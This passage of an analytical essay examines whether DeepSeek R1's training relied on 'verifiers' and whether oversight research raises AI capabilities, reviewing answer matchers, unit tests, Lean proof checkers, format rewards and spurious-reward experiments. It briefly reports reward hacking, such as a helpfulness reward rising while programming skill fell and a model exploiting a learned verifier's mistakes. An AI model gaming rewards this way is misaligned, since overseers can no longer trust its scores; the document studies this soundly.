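Language models don't meet this condition well. When a model chooses one token at a time, its situation is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single choices then essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. In the example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that learning from outcomes will be practical for a model like R1. Standard guarantees for process supervision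 depend on the same coefficient, so this doesn't make step labels better.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward rule is among the candidates and that the data are fixed in advance, whereas R1-Zero kept generating new responses as it learned. Some of the same researchers study learning from newly generated data in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025). They give an algorithm that explores efficiently from outcomes alone under a related coverage condition. They also construct a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d features, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d when learning from outcomes but roughly with d² when learning from step rewards.

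In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) argues that long chains of reasoning fall outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues' theorem. In Emadi's model, each later step weakens the evidence about an earlier one by some factor. If 85% of the signal survives each step, about 4% remains after 20 steps and 0.03% after 50. Sampling more responses from the same starting point has limited benefit because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.25, even an unlimited number of responses would provide no more information than four independent ones.

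R1-Zero nevertheless learned to write solutions thousands of tokens long from a reward at the end. This doesn't contradict Emadi's result, because Emadi's steps are changes in the logical state of a solution, not tokens. It does show that the signal was strong enough for competition problems when training used millions of scored responses. The case for the view rests mainly on R1-Zero's success, and the theory helps by showing that step-by-step feedback has no general statistical advantage large enough to make that success implausible.

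### The learned verifiers in R1's later training

The released R1 is a different model from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek did use learned verifiers to train it. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, starting again from the same base model:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
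3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, including writing and factual questions.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps, on both reasoning and general requests.

In the last 400 steps of the final stage, two reward models scored responses to general requests. One scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, after DeepSeek-V3 chose the better response in each pair. The other scored safety and was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training against the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a case where the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

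A learned verifier also affected R1's reasoning data. The third stage's examples included about 600,000 reasoning solutions, and DeepSeek kept only those that passed a check. DeepSeek-V3 checked some of them, using both the response and the reference answer. The example prompt included an instruction to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion. DeepSeek's decision not to use neural reward models therefore applied to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but not to every step that shaped R1's reasoning.

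The scores at different stages give some idea of how much this mattered:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
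| ArenaHard (user preference) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

R1-Zero already had almost all of R1's mathematical ability and scored higher than R1 on the science questions. The final stage brought large gains on tests of user preference, as one would expect from a reward for helpfulness. The Codeforces programming rating also rose by almost 300 points in the final stage, but that stage combined reward models with programmatic checks, so the scores don't show which was responsible.

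The claim that R1 was trained without a verifier is therefore false of the whole model, even in the narrow sense of "verifier". It is true of R1-Zero, and the mathematics scores suggest that R1-Zero is the place to look for the source of the reasoning gains.

### What is left of the charge

This evidence weakens the narrow reading, which holds that research on learned verifiers produced the capability gains. DeepSeek-R1 was the most prominent success of the period, and DeepSeek obtained most of the gain without a learned verifier, after trying process reward models and finding them not worth the overhead.

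The damage is limited, because research on a technique can contribute to a result that doesn't use it. Researchers working on learned verifiers may develop algorithms, datasets or training habits that others keep after dropping the verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* hints at this by listing the paper that introduced GRPO among studies of process-based rewards in its review of earlier work. R1-Zero's recipe shows what DeepSeek needed in the end, but one would have to trace how DeepSeek arrived at that recipe to learn what it owed to research on verifiers.

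The broad reading is almost unaffected, because it counts training against checks of any kind. Some usage in the field also supports it. DeepSeek's conclusion lists "a reliable verifier" as one of the keys to R1's reasoning, and *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* reserves "verifier-free" for a method that uses neither rules nor models to check answers, which would exclude R1-Zero. The defender's only reply to this reading is the answer-key argument, which depends on limiting oversight research to problems whose answers nobody can simply look up.

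## The case that an answer checker is a verifier

On the opposing view, a verifier is anything that checks a proposed solution, whether it is a program or a neural network. A program compared R1-Zero's answers with a key throughout its training, so by this definition R1-Zero always had a verifier. Current usage mostly supports this view, and so does a much older definition from computer science. Concluding from it that R1 confirms the charge against oversight research would take a further argument.

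### What researchers call these programs

*Tulu 3*, which introduced RLVR in November 2024, called the function that replaces the reward model a "verification function" and paired every training prompt with a "binary verifier". The verifier for mathematics problems is an answer matcher, while the verifier for instructions with checkable constraints depends on the prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for at least 300 words, a program can count them. The answer-key argument doesn't quite fit these instructions, because nobody has written down a correct response in advance.

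The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward, and found that the verifiable reward worked better alone. They could add the two because both are numbers that score a response, which is probably one reason researchers use the same word for programs and networks.

*DeepSeek-R1* similarly describes its check on mathematics answers as "rule-based verification". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides verifiers into rule-based and model-based ones and gives R1 as an example of training with the rule-based kind. It also combines the two in a "hybrid verifier", in which the model-based verifier reviews only the responses that the rule-based one has rejected. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), which is about more efficient fine-tuning, describes RLVR as using "a rule-based or programmatic verifier". *DARL* (2026), which is about encouraging varied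 answers, defines a rule-based verifier as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each answer. These researchers were not arguing about oversight research, so they had no reason to broaden the meaning of "verifier".

But most of this usage is too recent to show what the critics meant. Ren and colleagues published their complaint four months before *Tulu 3* appeared, when the best-known "verifiers" for language models were trained networks like those of Cobbe and colleagues. Researchers also use the vocabulary loosely. DeepSeek calls its fixed rules a "rule-based reward model" in one passage, although they include no trained model.

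### The verifier in complexity theory

Computer scientists used the word "verifier" long before anyone trained language models. In complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, a verifier is a procedure that checks a proposed proof. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) explains the class of problems called NP in terms of two machines: a *prover*, which may take exponentially long to find a proof, and a *verifier*, which must check the proof in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

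Poremba and Bun (2026) still teach a version of this definition in *BU CS 332*, a course at Boston University. They define a verifier as a deterministic algorithm V that takes a problem w and a proposed proof c, called a certificate. The correct answer to w is "yes" exactly when V accepts the pair (w, c) for some c.

One of their examples asks whether a network of one-way roads contains a route from town s to town t that visits every town exactly once. Finding such a route can take a very long time, but checking a proposed one is easy:

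1. Check that every town appears in the list exactly once.
2. Check that the list starts with s and ends with t.
3. Check that a road leads from each town to the next.

If the list passes all three checks, the verifier accepts it. The verifier is a short, fixed program that nobody has to train.

In RLVR, the language model corresponds to the prover and the checker to the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues put no limit on the prover's computing power, and the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works. A weak machine can therefore check a much stronger one, which is close to what oversight researchers want.

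The parallel is weaker for an answer matcher than for the route checker, because an answer matcher needs a key for every problem, while the route checker works on any network of roads without knowing a solution. Goldwasser and colleagues also require that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false statement with more than a tiny probability. An answer matcher accepts a correct number reached by bad reasoning, and a test suite accepts a program that fails only on inputs nobody tested. Of the common programmatic checkers, a proof checker comes closest to their definition. Complexity theory therefore supports the claim that a verifier doesn't have to learn anything, but it also sets a standard of reliability that many programs used in RLVR don't meet.

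### Marks or examples

A third argument comes from *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), which defines verification by the information a model learns from. In its *verifier-based* methods, a model produces its own responses and an annotator gives each one a reward. In its *verifier-free* methods, the model imitates solutions from an expert, such as a person or a stronger model, and receives no reward.

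Setlur and colleagues count R1 as verifier-based because it learned from outcome rewards, and they note that their definition does "*not* necessarily require a learned verifier". But they count some methods as verifier-free even when an answer check selects the examples, because the model learns by imitating them. In one experiment, they sampled responses until one was correct, then trained the model on the correct responses. By this standard, the third stage of R1's training was verifier-free, although DeepSeek had checked the 600,000 reasoning solutions it used there.

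Setlur and colleagues wanted to know which approach makes better use of long responses. They let the model write up to a fixed number of tokens. It earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution, and then one point for each token left before the limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a model earns about 800 points if it solves the problem after 200 tokens, and about 200 if it takes 800. This reward favours speed as well as correctness. R1-Zero's reward had no bonus for speed, and its responses became longer during training.

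Their result depends on two properties of the base model, the model before this training. The first is *heterogeneity*, which measures how much the reward varies with the model's choices as it writes. Suppose the model solves a problem in 200 tokens half the time and 800 tokens the other half. Its reward is 800 or 200, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 300, so it is quite heterogeneous on this problem. A model that always writes the same solution has no heterogeneity.

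The second property, *anti-concentration*, means that the model has a reasonable chance of doing clearly better than its average. Setlur and colleagues set the threshold at the mean plus σ√κ, where σ is the heterogeneity and κ limits how far the expert's behaviour may differ from the base model's. With κ at 0.5, the threshold in the example is about 712 points, and half of the responses exceed it. If the model wrote the short solution only once in a million attempts, almost no responses would exceed the threshold, and training on rewards would rarely find a better response to reinforce.

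### The gap between the two methods

In the comparison, the imitator receives n expert solutions, and the other learner receives n of the base model's own responses with their rewards. The error is the difference in expected reward between the trained model and the best expert that stays close enough to the base model.

For imitation, Setlur and colleagues prove that the error can be at least of order σ/√n. In the worst case, σ grows in proportion to the token limit, so the error is of order H/√n. For a simple verifier-based method, they prove that the error is at most of order

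H / (c · n)

where c is the chance of clearing the bar. If c stays constant, this is of order H/n. The table sets n equal to H and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Token limit H and examples n | Error with verification, H/n | Error with imitation, H/√n | Imitation error as a share of the maximum reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 1 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 64 | 1.6% |
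| 16,384 | 1 | 128 | 0.8% |

When n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the methods grows as √H. The rates differ roughly because an expert's choices vary at random, while the reward for a given response is fixed. An imitator has to estimate probabilities from samples, and the error in those estimates shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. With noiseless rewards, a few examples can be enough to rule out a wrong idea of what counts as correct.

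The gap in points grows with H, but the maximum number of points grows proportionally faster, so the imitator loses a smaller share of the maximum, as the last column shows. Setlur and colleagues argue that the extra points still matter. At high token limits, an expert that stays close to the base model can keep improving only by solving new problems, so an imitator that falls further behind is missing solutions, not just taking longer.

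The results have two other limits. The imitation result is a worst case, so it shows only that some experts are this hard to imitate. The verification result concerns an algorithm that trains a verifier. The algorithm uses the n rewards to find all the candidate scoring rules that fit them well, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of those rules. Setlur and colleagues distinguish this from R1's training, which used known rewards on a fixed set of problems. Their definition doesn't require a learned verifier, but the method in their proof uses one.

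### Experiments with Llama and s1

The experiments also use learned verifiers. Setlur and colleagues began with an artificial task for GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Each problem consists of five numbers, which a hidden code turns into five others, and a response is correct if it contains those five in a row. As the token limit rose, a model trained to imitate an expert fell further behind that expert. A model trained by reinforcement learning against a learned verifier nearly matched the expert until the limit became very high. At very high limits the verifier was less accurate, and the model probably began to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

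The mathematics experiments used Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on the MATH problems. Each example for imitation joined several wrong solutions to a correct one, so that the model would learn to keep revising. The verifier-based method sampled many separate solutions and used a trained outcome verifier to choose among them. The labels for training that verifier came from answer matching.

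With 16,384 training examples, the verifier-based method used tokens about eight times as efficiently as imitation. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it used training data about six times as efficiently. The base models also seemed to meet the theory's conditions, since roughly a quarter of their correct responses passed the threshold when κ was 0.5. Imitation did better on problems with low heterogeneity, as the theory suggests, but these were a minority.

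In the last comparison, Setlur and colleagues looked at s1, a model that other researchers had trained to imitate reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models and had given a way to think for longer on demand. They compared s1 with sampling many short responses and letting a trained verifier choose one. With the same amount of computation, the verifier's choices were more accurate on both MATH and AIME problems.

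These results are good evidence that checking adds something imitation lacks, at least when a model's solutions vary a lot. They are weaker evidence about programs like DeepSeek's. In the mathematics experiments, the verifier only chose among finished solutions, because reinforcement learning with long responses would have taken too much compute. None of the experiments rewarded a model directly with a programmatic checker, so R1-Zero is better evidence that doing so works.

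### Different meanings of "verifier-free"

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* uses "verifier-free" differently from Setlur and colleagues. It applies the term to a method, VeriFree, in which the model writes only the reasoning and the trainers add the reference answer at the end. The reward is the probability that the model would have given that answer itself.

Suppose that, after reasoning, the model has a 60% chance of writing the reference answer. An answer matcher would give a reward of 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. If only one form of the answer counts as correct, the average reward is the same, so the two methods have the same objective, but VeriFree's reward is less noisy. Removing the check therefore changes less than the name VeriFree suggests, because the reference answer still determines what the model learns.

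The same training method can count as having a verifier in one paper and lacking one in another:

| Training method | If only networks count | In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* | In Setlur and colleagues' terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward from an answer matcher, as in R1-Zero | No verifier | Verifier-based | Verifier-based |
| Reward from a network that judges answers | Verifier | Verifier-based | Verifier-based |
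| Reward from the probability of the reference answer | No verifier | Verifier-free | Probably verifier-based, since the model's own reasoning gets a reward |
| Imitation of another model's solutions | No verifier | Not part of the comparison | Verifier-free |

R1-Zero has a verifier under both published classifications, so the people who call DeepSeek's programs verifiers have the better case on usage alone.

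### From the word to the charge

Suppose that a critic of oversight research accepts this conclusion about the word. The critic could then reason as follows:

1. The charge was that training against checks raises capabilities.
2. Outcome rewards are checks.
3. Training on outcome rewards greatly improved R1's reasoning.
4. Therefore, R1 confirms the charge.

The second premise is true if the answer matcher is a verifier, and R1-Zero's results support the third. The problem is in the first premise, which no longer mentions oversight research. Ren and colleagues complained about methods that researchers had developed for scalable oversight, not about training against checks wherever it came from. If the premise stays as it is, the argument shows only that a training method works. To say anything about oversight research, it needs another premise:

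1. The charge was that oversight research raises capabilities by supplying checks to train against.
2. Outcome rewards are checks.
3. Training on outcome rewards greatly improved R1's reasoning.
4. **Oversight research supplied the checks that DeepSeek used, or brought that kind of training into use.**
5. Therefore, R1 confirms the charge.

The fourth premise is a claim about history, so no definition of "verifier" can establish it. The route checker, for example, meets the strictest definition available, yet AI safety research contributed nothing to it.

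"Supplied" could also mean several things. Oversight researchers didn't invent answer keys, but they might have developed algorithms or datasets that made training on them work, or persuaded companies to try it sooner. A critic has to say which of these happened and give evidence for it.

### A charge against all reinforcement learning

The wide definition causes another problem for the critic because, if any procedure that computes a reward is a verifier, the charge applies to every use of reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning".

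Lambert's examples of successful reinforcement learning include chip design, self-driving and video games. A game's scoring rules check a player's moves much as an answer key checks a solution. A system that learns to play well from the score has therefore become more capable by training against a check, but nobody would blame oversight research for that. Setlur and colleagues' definition leaves out imitation, so the charge wouldn't cover all of machine learning, but it would still cover far more than oversight research.

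The critic could narrow the definition to checks on language models' answers. The narrower definition excludes video games, but it still includes any script that grades a multiple-choice test and gives no reason to connect such scripts with oversight.

It would be better to restrict the definition to checks on work that people can't easily judge, because that is what oversight research is about. But this would exclude R1's mathematics training, because DeepSeek chose problems with known answers. Unit tests are a harder case, but programmers wrote them for reasons other than supervising AI systems. The critic seems to need a wide definition to include R1 and a narrow one to single out oversight research.

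### A possible reply

None of the critics seems to have answered this objection, so the reply here is a reconstruction. It combines the late-stage argument that Ren and colleagues list with DeepSeek's account of what its method can't yet do.

Someone who holds the broad reading could drop the claim that oversight research contributed to R1 and instead cite R1 as evidence of how valuable a good check is. R1-Zero's reasoning improved greatly with little besides hard problems, a reliable check and a lot of computation. Programs can reliably check answers for only some tasks, and *DeepSeek-R1* calls for new ways to define rewards for "less verifiable problems". Oversight researchers are trying to supply checks for such problems. If they succeed, developers could use those checks in the same kind of training and perhaps get similar gains on a much wider range of tasks.

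This reply does single out oversight research, because people who write game rules or answer keys aren't trying to score work that nobody can judge. It also makes the late-stage argument more concrete. In 2024, Ren and colleagues could list that argument only as an intuition, but R1 is now an example of how much a model can gain from a reliable training signal.

The reply also turns the charge from a claim about what oversight research has done into a prediction about what it will do. The prediction assumes that checks on hard-to-judge work would stay as reliable under long training as an answer key did. DeepSeek's trouble with neural reward models is a reason to doubt this assumption.

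It also assumes that these checks would come from oversight researchers, but others are already trying to extend RLVR beyond mathematics and programming. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* reports that some had replaced the rules with a learned verifier, a language model that judges whether an answer matches the reference. The paper compares this approach with its own method, VeriFree, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33.3% before training, 47.0% after training with a learned verifier and 46.9% after training with VeriFree. Both methods need a reference answer, though, so neither can be used on the tasks that matter most to the reply, where nobody knows the answer.

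A commenter on *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* would support research on superhuman supervision for specific matters of human values, such as wellbeing, but would leave supervision in general to capabilities researchers. This division fits the reconstructed reply well. If the danger is that a new check lets developers train models on new tasks, then the effect of an oversight project depends on which tasks its checks can score. A critic would have to argue the charge separately for each project, and a method that helps people judge proofs would be more open to it than one that only detects when a model is lying.

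## What answer keys, unit tests and format rewards each check

So far the dispute has been about whether a program or a neural network does the checking, but checkers differ in two other ways. They may compare a response with a known answer, a set of tests, a formal statement or nothing at all, and they may inspect the final answer, the individual steps or only the layout.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* groups different kinds of checker together as verifiers: an exact comparison of two strings, a program called Math-Verify that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal, a language model that replies yes or no, and a program that runs code against test cases. Only the language model is a neural network, but like the first two, it compares an answer with the key. The researchers hide the graded model's reasoning from this verifier to avoid biasing its verdict.

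Gupta and Joshi sort checkers by what they compare a response with, which separates answer matchers from programs that execute code or proofs. But their third group, model-based verifiers, has a network in common and not an object of comparison. Most of the judges they describe in it use a reference answer, as an answer matcher does. It seems clearer to keep the three properties apart:

| Checker | What judges | What it compares the response with | What it inspects |
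| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer matcher | Program | Reference answer | Final answer |
| Unit-test suite | Program | Expected results for chosen inputs | What the code does on those inputs |
| Proof checker | Program | Formal statement | Every step of the proof |
| Format reward | Program | Nothing except a template | Layout |
| Language model given the reference answer | Network | Reference answer | Usually the final answer |
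| Outcome reward model | Network | Nothing | Whole solution |
| Process reward model | Network | Nothing | Each step |
| VeriFree | The model in training | Reference answer | The reasoning, through the probability it gives to that answer |

You can infer little about the other two columns from the type of judge. For example, a proof checker is a program that inspects steps, while a language model with an answer key is a network that usually doesn't.

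### Answer matching

An answer matcher ignores the working, so a reward from it is evidence of good reasoning but does not prove it. The evidence is weaker when the answer is easy to reach by accident.

Multiple-choice questions, which made up a good part of R1-Zero's training problems, can reward guessing. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of its attempts, gets all of those right, and guesses among four options on the rest. It earns a reward on 55% of its attempts, and about 27% of the rewarded responses are guesses. With ten options, the share of guesses falls to 13%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) adds that real models don't guess evenly. If the wrong options are implausible, a model can eliminate them and reach the right one with poor reasoning, so the quality of the wrong options affects what the model learns from the reward.

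*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training on answers can still improve reasoning because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's responses in GRPO reason soundly, and 90% of those end in the right answer, compared with 20% of the others. The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so a sound response has an average advantage of about +0.70 and an unsound one about −0.70. Some unsound responses are rewarded and some sound ones penalised, but the average update favours sound reasoning. The effect shrinks as the two success rates approach each other.

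The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracks two measures of the quality of a model's written reasoning during training on outcome rewards. They fell on some tasks, but on the hardest level of the MATH problems one rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and the other from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning improves when a model can't succeed without it. This seems plausible and would help explain why competition problems worked so well for DeepSeek.

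### Unit tests

A test suite checks whether a program does what it should, but only on the inputs somebody chose. For example, if a function should return the absolute value of a number and the tests use only the inputs 0, 3 and 10, a function that returns its input unchanged passes all of them. Adding −4 would catch the error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates on a standard benchmark by up to 19% to 29%.

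A test that checks whether a function returns 4 as the absolute value of −4 needs someone to supply the 4, so a suite of such tests is an answer key for a few inputs. It's more flexible than an ordinary answer key because it accepts any program that produces the right results. Other tests don't need stored results. A test of a sorting function, for example, can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. This is much closer to the route checker from complexity theory, which could check a proposed solution without having one stored.

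### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes its statement. The kernel needs no reference answer or example of a correct proof, and it rejects any proof that contains a false step. Among existing checkers, it would be a good model for how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do, at least in mathematics.

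The weak point is the formal statement, because, as Gupta and Joshi explain, the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose a problem concerns two positive numbers a and b with a + b = 1 and ab = 1/5, and someone types ab = 1 instead. No such numbers exist, because two positive numbers that sum to 1 have a product of at most 1/4. Anything follows from contradictory conditions, so Lean would accept a proof that a = 7.

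Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi summarize an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that reported 4,833 findings in five benchmarks of formal proofs, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof of the fault. Some statements were vacuously true, like the example above, which makes models look better than they are, while others were impossible to prove, which makes models look worse.

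Lean can also stand in for an answer key. In one method that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model's most common answer to a problem serves as the key only if it passes a check by Lean proof. Training this way gave nearly the same average score across nine benchmarks as training with true answers (35.40 versus 35.56 for one model). But the system first has to translate each answer into a formal statement, and the kernel's guarantee doesn't cover that step. Roughly one in six of the answers the system accepted was wrong (a precision of 84.5%).

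### Format rewards

A format reward is rule-based in the same sense as an answer matcher. Both are fixed programs that take little compute and use no neural network. But if a format rule only checks that the answer box contains something, a wrong answer in the box earns full marks. The term "rule-based" describes how the reward is computed, not whether it depends on the answer being correct.

A format reward helps the answer matcher indirectly, because the matcher can't credit an answer it can't find. Some of the early improvement in a training run may therefore come from the model learning where to put answers it could already produce.

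Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured how much a model improves when the reward carries little or no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and changed only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Which responses earn it | Change on MATH-500 |
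| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers | Those that match the answer key | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 answers from the original model | +27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Those that match a popular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | About half of all responses, by coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Those with a non-empty answer box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding true answers. Rewarding wrong answers produced a larger gain than the coin toss. For that run, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and used that answer as the key. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the truth, so most of the reasoning behind them was sound. The program in this run was an ordinary answer matcher using an incorrect key.

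The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one, but OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with true answers. With Meta's Llama models, spurious rewards mostly had little effect or lowered the score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, it gained 15.3 points from true answers and about 10 from each of the format, wrong-answer and random rewards. The 2025 AIME came out after developers had finished collecting the models' training data. On that test, true answers helped clearly more than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

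### Why a coin toss helped

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. About 61% of these solutions were right, a much higher rate than for its plain-language solutions. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions containing Python to 95.6%.

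They could get much of the improvement without any training. Starting each response with a sentence announcing a solution in Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code reasoning explains only part of the improvement. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses also had to avoid Python, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500.

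It's less clear how random rewards could strengthen any habit, because each response's expected advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move the model. With ε at 0.2, a batch can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Clipping therefore leaves more room for the model's existing habits to grow. When they removed it, training on random rewards no longer reliably improved scores, which drifted up or down by chance. They offered this account as a hypothesis in 2025, but in their 2026 revision they present it as the explanation and write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

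Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful, although clipping does make the model's output less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. They explain this by saying that an accurate model writes fewer wrong responses for the random reward to reinforce, so it suffers less damage. This seems better at explaining why strong models don't get worse than why they improve. As Shao and colleagues note, when most of the rewarded responses are right, most of the penalized ones are right too.

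Others suspect *contamination*, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation and studies how training on spurious rewards could switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

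The newest work suggests that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got such gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more carefully chosen and task-focused data. They trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards, so luck in the rewards couldn't explain any difference. Over 16 runs, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points with one set of responses and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier version gained 2.9 and 0.6.

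In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. They conclude that training can bring out abilities a model has but doesn't reliably use, even without any information about which answers are right.

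Their most striking numbers, however, come from the best runs, and the averages are much lower. With one set of responses, the later version of OLMo 2 reached 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. Someone who wanted to use the 80% model would first have to find it among the 16 by testing them on problems with known answers, so they would still need an answer key at the end of training.

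Low starting scores may also explain part of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a model can do with a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its prompt that adding meaningless placeholder text could raise its score considerably. Chen and colleagues report a similar objection from Oertell and colleagues, whose runs with random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes worsened it.

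### Does verification drive the improvement?

These results show that when a model improves after training against a checker, the checker may not be the cause. For some models and tests, rewards assigned by coin flip would have produced most of the improvement. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family, so the problem affects much of the evidence about RLVR. It affects learned verifiers as much as programs. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious rewards as a control, much as a drug trial includes a placebo.

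But they don't show that verification is unimportant. True answers did best in every comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they were the only reward that worked well on OLMo 2 and on the clean test that Gupta and Joshi cite. Training with them also seems to have taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B something beyond a choice of style, since its use of Python rose at first and then fell as its reasoning in plain language became more accurate.

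R1-Zero gained about 62 points on the 2024 AIME, roughly six times what Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from random rewards on the same exam. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but it would be surprising if random rewards could account for most of a gain that large. Training DeepSeek-V3-Base on random rewards for the same number of steps would test this properly.

Even a correct answer key may not teach a model anything new, and may only make it use what it already knows. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes from a study of arithmetic that RLVR changes which outputs a model prefers but leaves its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. If this holds generally, an answer key does more to select existing abilities than to teach new ones. The charge against oversight research doesn't depend much on this distinction, because a model that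 reliably uses an ability it once used only occasionally is more capable in practice, whatever has happened inside it.

### A learned verifier that learned from an answer key

Some well-known methods are hard to classify as either programs or networks. Cobbe and colleagues trained a network that could score solutions without an answer key, but all the labels it learned from came from an answer matcher.

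After every token, the verifier predicted whether the final answer would be right. It could therefore score unfinished solutions, like a process reward model, but it didn't predict whether each step was correct. A version that scored only complete solutions learned faster at first and then fell behind. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting throughout the solution encouraged the network to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing answers.

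With few training problems, the verifier was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. With the full set of 7,500 school-level problems, it improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. This gain from a learned verifier is a good example for the narrow reading of the charge. But a large solver with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which suggested to Cobbe and colleagues that the verifier was relying on fairly crude signs of a good solution. Giving it more than 400 solutions to choose from also made the results worse, probably because it scored some of the extra wrong solutions highly.

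R1-Zero and Cobbe and colleagues' verifier were both trained using answer keys. DeepSeek used the keys directly to train the model that solved the problems, while Cobbe and colleagues used them to train a second network that could judge solutions without a key. On a narrow reading, only Cobbe and colleagues' work is verifier research, although both methods depend on somebody having written down the answers.

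### Networks that compare answers

DeepSeek had used a network with an answer key before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes two "reward models" for training the chat version of V3, which came from the same base model as R1. One is a set of rules that checks boxed answers and runs programming solutions against test cases. The other is a trained network. When a question has a free-form reference answer, the network checks whether the response matches it. When a question has no definite answer, as in creative writing, the network scores the response using only the question. The network therefore belongs in two rows of the table.

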